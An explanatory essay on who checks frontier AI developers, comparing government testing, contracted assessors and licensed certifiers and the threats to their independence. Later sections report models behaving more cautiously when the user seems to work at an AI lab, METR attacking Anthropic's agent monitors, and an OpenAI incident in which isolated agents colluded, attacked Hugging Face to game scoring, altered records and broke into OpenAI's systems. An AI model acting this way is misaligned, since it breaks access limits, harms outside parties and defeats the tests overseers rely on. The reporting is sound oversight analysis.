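# Who should check AI developers: government oversight, independent certifiers, and how certifiers are kept independent

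## What does overseeing an AI developer involve, and who can do it?

Overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) developers means checking whether they keep their systems as safe as they claim, and acting on the findings. Most of the debate is about frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies test their own models and report the results. Outsiders struggle to confirm those reports because much of the evidence is in unreleased models, training records and internal documents, and interpreting it takes specialist skill. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Several of them work for organisations that would provide the extra scrutiny, but the comparison is hard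 to dispute.

An assessor is any outside person or body that does part of this checking, such as a government laboratory or an audit firm. AI assurance means gathering evidence about a system or its developer and giving other people a reasoned judgement on it. In the United States, most of it is still voluntary. The federal government settled the details of its hacking tests for advanced models in August 2026, but developers choose whether to take part (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Illinois, however, has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies.

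### The jobs

Older industries long ago split this kind of work into separate jobs. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence. Someone writes the requirements, someone gathers evidence, and someone states that the product meets the requirements. Later checks confirm that it still does, and another body vouches for the checkers. Overseeing an AI developer involves the same jobs, plus some that matter only after something has gone wrong.

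Setting the standard means deciding what counts as safe enough, and a mistake here undermines every later step. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot could pass a standard that covers only its cord and still have a dangerous heating element. They also prefer performance standards, which state what a product must do, to design standards, which state how to build it. A performance standard for AI might be "No user can get a workable bioweapon recipe out of this model." A rule prescribing one particular method of safety training would be a design standard, and it would quickly become outdated.

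Testing the model and auditing the company are separate jobs because they catch different problems. Testers examine what the model does, while auditors examine the organisation around it, including who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether staff follow the published safety policy, and who can overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can do harm without reaching the public, for instance while the company uses it internally, so good test results on a released product leave much unexamined. Both jobs also need repeating because developers change their systems constantly, and a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

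Someone with the authority to judge the evidence must then decide, for example, whether completing 12 of 100 hacking tasks counts as a pass or a fail. Deciding what to do about the verdict is a separate job. After a bad report, the developer might delay the release, limit it to a few customers or retrain the model. It might also release the model on schedule if nobody has the power to prevent that.

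Three more jobs deal with failure. The first is investigating incidents. Shortly before the August announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. After such an event, someone has to establish what happened and whether earlier checks should have caught it. The second is punishing rule violations, since a failed test that carries no penalty is easy to ignore. For children's products, US regulators combine compulsory outside testing with civil and criminal penalties and a recall system. The third is supervising the assessors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but Desai has a commercial interest in it as the head of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance.

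### Who does the checking, and what kind of check it is

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* sorts checkers by their relation to the product. The first party is generally the maker, the second party is the buyer or user, and the third party is an independent body with no stake in dealings between the other two. OpenAI makes a first-party check when it tests its own model, and a hospital makes a second-party check when it tries out a chatbot before buying it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acted as a third party when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. NIST lists government separately because only government's role comes from regulation.

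NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, treats first-party checks as the usual starting point for an outside evaluation. In ordinary trade, a maker may declare its own product compliant. Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits cases where failure would do little harm, penalties are adequate, or sellers can pull bad products from the market. It suits frontier AI poorly because the possible harm is large and nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

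Four words for kinds of checking recur in laws and company announcements, often loosely:

- Evaluation is testing what a model can do or how it behaves. Example: a laboratory gives a model 100 hacking tasks and counts how many it completes.
- An audit compares a company's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria. Example: an auditor reads the access logs to see whether only the staff named in the security policy can copy the weights.
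- Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a system, company or person meets a standard. Example: a certifier confirms that a developer's procedures satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation.
- Accreditation is a formal statement by an authority that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to certify others. Example: UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, has been piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

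An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company could hold one while selling a model that is good at writing malware. Accreditation is even less direct evidence about the model, because UKAS would vouch for the certifier without having tested any AI system.

Researchers define some of these terms differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after a system is in use, and "assurance" for the wider and more constructive process. Brundage and colleagues include company practices in the audit. The disagreement over "third party" matters more. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, this would allow assessors from another department of the same company, whom NIST's definition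 would exclude.

### Three ways to divide the work

Governments can do most of the checking themselves. Developers can voluntarily contract with private assessors. Or a government can license private assessors and require or encourage developers to use one. In AI policy, these licensed assessors are often called independent verification organizations. The table shows each arrangement in its simplest form.

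| Job | Government-led | Private by contract | Private under government licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Legislature or agency | Developer's own policy, or an industry standard the developer picks | Government sets the goals; assessors may write the detailed tests |
| Testing the model | Government laboratory | Evaluator hired by the developer | Licensed assessor |
| Auditing the company | Government inspectors | Audit firm hired by the developer | Licensed assessor |
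| Issuing a verdict | Agency | Hired assessor, if the contract asks for a verdict | Licensed assessor |
| Deciding what follows | Agency, if it has legal power; otherwise the developer | Developer | Regulator or developer, depending on the law |
| Investigating incidents | Agency | Developer, with any outsiders it invites | Regulator, drawing on the assessor's records |
| Punishing breaches | Regulator and courts | Customers and courts, under general law | Regulator and courts; the assessor can withdraw a certificate |
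| Supervising the assessors | Legislature, courts and public auditors | An accreditation body, if the assessor seeks accreditation | Licensing agency |

All three forms of oversight are already in use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, tests advanced models for the US government, and the UK AI Security Institute does the same in Britain. Much of the other outside testing that involves confidential access happens under private contracts. The licensed form is routine for physical goods. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories to test products for American workplaces, and continues to audit the laboratories afterwards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves private certifiers for radio transmitters and requires them to take samples of products already on sale and report to it every year. Countries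 combine these forms, and one developer may face two of them at around the same time.

### One model, three arrangements

A hypothetical developer called Marlpit plans to release a new model in six weeks, unaware of two problems. The model's safeguards against hacking fail when a user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. In addition, forty contractors can copy the model's weights, although the company's published policy limits that access to a dozen named employees.

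Suppose the government does the checking, under a voluntary agreement like those CAISI has with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agency picks testers from its own staff, and taxpayers pay them. Marlpit supplies the model along with a version that has its safeguards reduced or removed, a frequent practice according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The testers find the hacking problem. They miss the contractors, because the agreement concerns models and nobody has asked for the company's access lists. Their report goes to Marlpit and to other government offices, and whether the public sees it is up to the government. (In September 2026 the White House had still not released even its framework for such tests, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).)

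The testers cannot stop the release. Nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Other officials may be able to block a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. By Transformer's account, that decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it.

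Now suppose that Marlpit hires an assessor by contract. It picks the firm, pays the fee and agrees the scope. If Marlpit asks only for a test of the model, the assessor finds the hacking problem but again misses the contractors. An audit that also covers security practices may find both. The report goes to Marlpit, and the contract governs what anyone else may read. Brundage and colleagues found that such contracts are typically confidential, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some published model reports do not name the outside evaluators. Only Marlpit can stop the release. However, a willing company can let an assessor in next week without waiting for a legislature.

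Under a licensing law, Marlpit must choose its assessor from a government list, and it usually still pays the assessor. The government can set a minimum scope, so the assessor has to examine access to the weights whether or not Marlpit wants it to. The law also settles who receives the report. For example, the regulator might get the full text and the public a summary. Licensing laws differ most in whether the assessor can stop a release. A radio transmitter needs a certificate from an FCC-approved body, so a refusal can keep it off the market. The draft Great American AI Act, a bill by two members of the US House of Representatives, would have CAISI license assessors and would require frontier developers to have one. As drafted, it would not make developers follow the assessor's recommendations, so Marlpit could read the findings about its forty contractors, change nothing and release the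 model on the planned day.

### The independence problem

In two of Marlpit's three cases, the company with the most to lose from a bad finding chose and paid the assessor. This threatens the assessor's independence, meaning its freedom, in fact and in appearance, to reach and report findings the company would dislike. An assessor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for it. NIST acknowledges, in a slide on the three kinds of party, that a third party has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the assessment. Commenters cited in NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warned that auditors who meet every formal test of independence can still be "captured" by those who pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says AI safety claims rest entirely on company-produced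 evaluations or company-selected vendors. "Entirely" is too strong, given the government institutes, but even they get access by agreement with the company.

Public bodies face a similar problem, but the pressure comes from political superiors rather than paying clients. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and it is the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in government while also testing the industry's products. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer reports that officials' dislike of Anthropic, his former employer, was part of the reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to allow publication where possible. By August the next director had also left, and Khanna (2026) wrote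 to the Commerce Department to ask why.

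## What can governments check themselves?

Government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union examine frontier models, but only the EU has a general legal power to make developers cooperate. American and British testers see an unreleased model because its developer has agreed to let them.

### The United States

A developer such as the hypothetical Marlpit can reach federal testers by two routes. The older route is through CAISI, which began under President Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the government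 renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI action plan. The terms of access can evidently change with the administration's priorities.

The newer route comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays down four steps:

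1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
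4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step is optional for the developer, and the order states that it authorises no compulsory licence or permit. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to the accountancy firm EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The classified tests cover only hacking, so a model would not qualify by being unusually good at designing pathogens. The tests might also miss Marlpit's faulty safeguards, because measuring how well a model can hack does not necessarily show how easily a user can persuade it to hack. The order never mentions CAISI, although CAISI's parent body, NIST, is among those to be consulted.

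The details are in the unpublished framework, which the White House finished by its deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not seen it before a briefing on 4 August. Companies that were not at the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they could not read about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to the president with 27 other organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that rules known only to the largest developers could favour those developers over smaller and open-source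 rivals and make regulatory capture easier.

Another objection is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a given model has crossed it, and nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on developers for money, but they would depend on the Pentagon, which also oversees the NSA. They would therefore give the NSA a competent second opinion, but one from within the national security establishment.

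The US government can still block a model using laws written for other purposes. It imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable only ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing power. The controls barred non-US citizens from using the models, and Forlini says this took both off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. Export controls are a clumsy substitute for a safety rule because they restrict who may receive a technology. In EY's reading, a general requirement to submit models for approval would probably need an act of Congress.

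### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also works by agreement with developers. A developer gives the institute's staff access to a model, often before release, and they look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. They tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to fix and how much to mention in the report that accompanies the model.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer, which suggests that the British testers are effective. This may not mean that CAISI found less, because companies write these reports and CAISI may have passed on findings that nobody published. Still, UK AISI has better connections within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it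 works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers, though. If Marlpit declined to take part, UK AISI would have to wait for the public release and test the model as any customer could. It could not make Marlpit hand over the list of people who can copy the weights.

### The European Union

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, could demand that list. The EU's AI Act places four extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents, and keeping it secure. The duties apply to models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the AI Office can also designate smaller models that it considers a systemic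 risk.

Under the Act, the office can enforce these duties by first asking the developer for documents. If those leave questions open, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. From 2 August 2026, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. General-purpose models need no approval before release, although private organisations called notified bodies check certain AI products before sale under separate rules. If Marlpit released its model on schedule, the office would most likely be investigating after the release.

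A scientific panel helps the office decide what to investigate. The Commission appointed 60 experts to it in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). Members must be independent of AI developers, and they can send the office a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alerts give people outside the bureaucracy a way to trigger an investigation, which neither the American nor the British system offers.

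The Act allows developers to evaluate their own models. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show how they will comply with the Act. Those who sign must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or they cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that companies complained that this went beyond the Act, while researchers including Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting group on technical risks, insisted that developers should not "grade their own homework". The developer first judges whether an exception applies and also chooses the evaluator, so the rule does more to bring in outside expertise than to make evaluators independent.

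### Which checks belong with the state?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked for an answer in nine cases from industries that already have auditors. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

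For each case, they estimated how dangerous the industry was and how hard it was to check. Their measures were rough. For example, they based severity on Britain's national risk register, public concern on the number of Google News results, and the scarcity of the necessary skills on salaries. They compared these scores with how much of the work public bodies did, from writing the tests to judging the results. Public bodies tended to do more where failures could be catastrophic, the information was sensitive, checking was difficult and a few firms dominated the market. Nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft safety fit this description. Radio devices are less dangerous and far too numerous for officials to test one by one, so private bodies do most of the checking.

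Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from this pattern. The first step is to ask whether the check is critical, meaning that the risks are severe or poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive, or the claims are hard to verify. If it is, they recommend that a public body or an assessor appointed by one do it. They would let companies choose their own assessors only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The second step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access for the number of checks needed, or could acquire them efficiently. The third is to pick the kind of assessor that fits both answers.

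Under the procedure, public bodies would run the most sensitive tests of frontier AI models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. One example is testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Private assessors under public oversight would handle standard benchmarks, audits of how the company manages risk, and most security audits. In Marlpit's case, government testers would look for the weak safeguards and a private auditor would examine the forty contractors.

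The small number of models supports giving the state a large role. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only about eighteen above the EU threshold in May 2026. The study is weaker support because it describes who does the checking in nine industries but does not measure how well they do it. It assumes that an arrangement that fits an industry's conditions will usually work. Offshore oil drilling, which the study did not cover, was dangerous and technically difficult, and the federal agency that inspected it failed badly.

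### Staff and money

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of auditing staff. They took the headcounts of public bodies in the other industries they studied and scaled them to the US generative AI market, worth about $25 billion in 2024. They also assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. Many of the staff would need technical expertise, as at the US Food and Drug Administration, where specialists make up over 70% of auditing teams. They call their figures rough, and revenue is a questionable guide to workload, since a company can double its sales without training another model. But a body that tests several models at once for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control would need teams for each threat.

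CAISI is far smaller than that. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including a temporary loan from a federal technology fund, and UK AISI's at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

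The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and earlier proposed a staff of 184. That would put CAISI roughly level with Britain and at the low end of what Stein and colleagues recommend.

| Body or proposal | Money per year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, regular funding | $10 million | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
| CAISI in 2026, including the loan | About $15 million | Same |
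| CAISI under the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House | $20 million | Not specified |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million | More than three times CAISI's |
| CAISI as proposed by IFP | At least $84 million | 184 |
| CAISI under the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Not specified |
| Public body as estimated by Stein and colleagues | No estimate | Hundreds |

IFP thinks autonomy matters more than size. It would give CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and place CAISI staff inside the companies. Those staff would learn far more than they could from a few weeks with a finished model, including how the companies use their systems internally. But after years of working alongside the people they inspect, they might come to share the companies' point of view. IFP would also let CAISI fund safety and security work at the same companies, for instance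 by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams. That would give CAISI some reason to report that the work it pays for is succeeding.

### What only a state can bring, and where it falls short

Governments' clearest advantage is that they can compel companies to hand over information. If a company withholds a document from a hired assessor, the assessor can complain or resign, but a regulator with the AI Office's powers can fine the company.

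Governments also know things that private assessors don't. To judge whether a model makes an attack easier, a tester needs to know what attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is classified. The NSA, for example, can compare a model's hacking with the methods of foreign intelligence services. A public body can also learn from every developer and apply lessons from one to the others. Stein and colleagues point out that private firms often have little incentive to share such lessons, citing oil companies' research on climate change.

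Finally, a public tester has no client. Its staff will still have jobs if Marlpit dislikes the report.

One weakness of government oversight is pay. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little short of $200,000 a year, while frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. The gap has not stopped CAISI from hiring well. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, and Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. But it would be harder to find hundreds of people willing to take such a pay cut.

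Public bodies are also slow to add staff when the work increases, which matters when developers release new models every few months. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts on call. Speed also depends on political will, as the block on Mythos and Fable showed.

Some of the secrecy comes from relying on classified knowledge. Test questions have to stay secret because a developer that obtained them could train a model to pass, and a detailed account of a vulnerability could help an attacker. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules of the process or explains why CAISI stopped publishing assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described the halt as a pause while officials put the executive order into effect. The halt was still in force in November, according to ABC News.

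Political direction of CAISI has become more explicit. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told ABC News that the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI's problem so far has been that decision-makers ignore it. Moving its officials closer to them may help, but it would also give the White House more chances to edit CAISI's findings.

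### When the inspector also promotes the industry

In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while keeping it secure (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An agency can both evaluate and promote an industry for a long time without noticing a conflict, until a test suggests that an important American company should delay its best product.

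The US Minerals Management Service is the standard example of how a government inspector can be compromised. The agency, part of the Interior Department, leased seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars in royalties from them, and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. In 2008 the department's inspector general had reported that staff in the royalty programme had taken gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with their employees. Another report, released a month after the explosion, described gifts to inspectors in Louisiana. One inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

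The presidential commission on the spill was more concerned with how the government had designed the agency than with these scandals. Stricter safety rules could slow drilling and reduce revenue, and revenue had taken priority for years. The agency had too few inspectors, trained them too little, and relied heavily on standards written by the oil industry's own trade association. The companies on the rig made the errors that caused the blowout, and an honest but understaffed agency might have missed them too. Even so, the case shows that paying inspectors from public funds does not make them independent. CAISI collects no royalties, but it is small, depends on companies for access, and belongs to a department that wants the industry to grow.

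Within weeks of the explosion, the interior secretary ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The equivalent for AI would be to take CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. IFP would keep it at Commerce, close to the government's experts on chips and export controls. Moving it to the Department of War would replace one conflict of interest with another, since that department is a large customer of the AI developers.

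The commission also wanted the safety agency's head to serve a fixed term, so that the head could stay on through a change of president. That stability would help CAISI, where Collin Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. But a fixed term may offer little protection in the United States. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, despite a law that gave the director a five-year term and limited the grounds for removal.

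A separate budget would make it harder for a displeased administration or Congress to weaken the agency by cutting its funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, and the spill commission recommended something similar for offshore drilling. Under this arrangement, companies pay for the oversight but don't choose the inspector. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI and its duties in law, so that abolishing it would take another act of Congress, but lawmakers would still decide its funding each year.

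Publishing findings is probably the cheapest safeguard, and it works even when the others fail. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so a carmaker that pressured the agency to improve a rating would have to explain those results away. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each assessment within a fixed time, leaving out classified details and anything that would help an attacker. Officials could still delay or soften a report, but withholding it entirely would be illegal.

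## How does outside assurance work when no law requires it?

If no law requires an outside check, one happens only if the developer agrees to it. The agreement is a private contract, and its terms, set before the work begins, limit what the assessor can find.

### What the contract settles

The developer usually asks for the check. It may want to find faults before a release or have something to show customers and officials. Customers can also ask for a check; a bank, for example, can refuse to buy an AI product from a company without a certificate.

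The two sides then agree on access. Testing a model through the same interface that customers use requires little trust. Finding out why it misbehaved may require its raw reasoning (the working text it writes before it answers), internal incident reports and time with staff. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need to talk to people.

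Assessors with good access to a model can still be misled about how it behaves. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported giving models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. An assessor working inside Marlpit might therefore see better behaviour than the public will. Chiodo wants assessors to sample a model's work without cues that anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen.

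The developer may pay the assessor a fee, or donors may fund the assessor. The developer may also pay in kind, usually by letting the assessor use its models for free.

The hardest term to negotiate is often control of the report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company, with about as much access as its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question". She has a point, because the details of how a company trained its model are a trade secret and may also explain why the model misbehaved.

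The developer decides what to do about a bad finding. If the assessor discovers Marlpit's faulty safeguards, the company has six weeks to fix them and may welcome the finding. If Marlpit chooses to release the model anyway, the assessor can withhold a certificate, decline further work or, if the contract allows, publish the finding.

Researchers can also test a public model without a contract, but companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief based on a study of seven leading developers. The brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, recommends a legal safe harbour for good-faith research. This would protect people who test released products, but it would not give anyone access to Marlpit's offices.

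### Research evaluators

Two kinds of organisation offer voluntary assurance. Research evaluators study what models can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Commercial certifiers check a company or product against a published standard and issue a certificate.

METR, probably the best-known research evaluator, accepts no payment from AI companies and refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Most of its money comes from foundations and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute also donates, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice. METR does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it studies. Its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

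METR publishes most of its assessments, at least in summary. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality to protect what developers share. The strictest level limits information to a closed group within METR. Developers have some reason to be cautious, because METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

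By contrast, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their users and developers, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as assessors receive in older industries. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but has a public purpose written into its charter. Apollo sees clear benefits in publishing its work, including criticism from academics and faster adoption of its methods by developers, but it weighs the possible harm before each release.

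Both positions are reasonable. Fees would let evaluators hire more people and put the cost on the companies that create the risk. Under METR's rule, charities subsidise some of the richest companies in the world, but METR will not lose income if a developer dislikes its findings. METR seems able to afford the rule for now, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

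Neither approach makes an evaluator an auditor. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work has expanded a great deal since then, but companies still choose whether to give it access.

### Commercial certifiers

Companies that sell to other businesses are more likely to want a certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, a company has to assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. The certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that people follow the procedures. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a buyer needs to read the scope as well as the title. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers.)

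In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks whether a service provider's controls protect its customers' data and systems. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers the examination together with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). According to Desai, whose own firm sells this kind of work, the combination includes technical tests of the agents, with new tests every quarter. Quarterly testing is an improvement on an annual visit because developers change their models so often.

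The table shows how each might deal with Marlpit's two problems.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Would it catch the forty contractors who can copy the weights? | Would it catch the faulty safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI work | Perhaps, if the auditor compares the access rules with practice | Unlikely, because the auditor does not attack the model |
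| SOC 2 | Controls over a service and its customers' data | Only if the system that stores the weights is in scope | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour and the controls around it | Unlikely | Perhaps, if the tests include requests split into harmless-looking steps |

All three are designed mainly for buyers. A hospital can use them to help judge whether a chatbot will leak patient records. They provide much less information about unreleased models, which may pose the greatest danger.

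### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The most detailed public example of voluntary assurance is the investigation of an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Many of the agents in the test found a way to communicate, and several hundred of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 29 July, sixteen days after the last significant attack, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, under contract to METR.

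Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their visits to OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The company originally planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. It gave them about 1,300 records of individual agents at work, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the agents' message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

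The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. This correction is useful because agents that try to deceive the scoring system undermine the tests that assessors rely on. The agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the records, although the investigators saw only obvious trial runs.

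OpenAI's control over the questions was a serious limitation. The day before the agreement, METR had published its own list of questions for such an investigation. Six of the seven questions that OpenAI accepted closely matched that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded three other topics on METR's list:

- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
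- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour

The last of these was one of the central questions that METR wanted such investigations to answer, according to The Decoder. The report also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under review. It therefore describes the agents' actions at length but gives very little information about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

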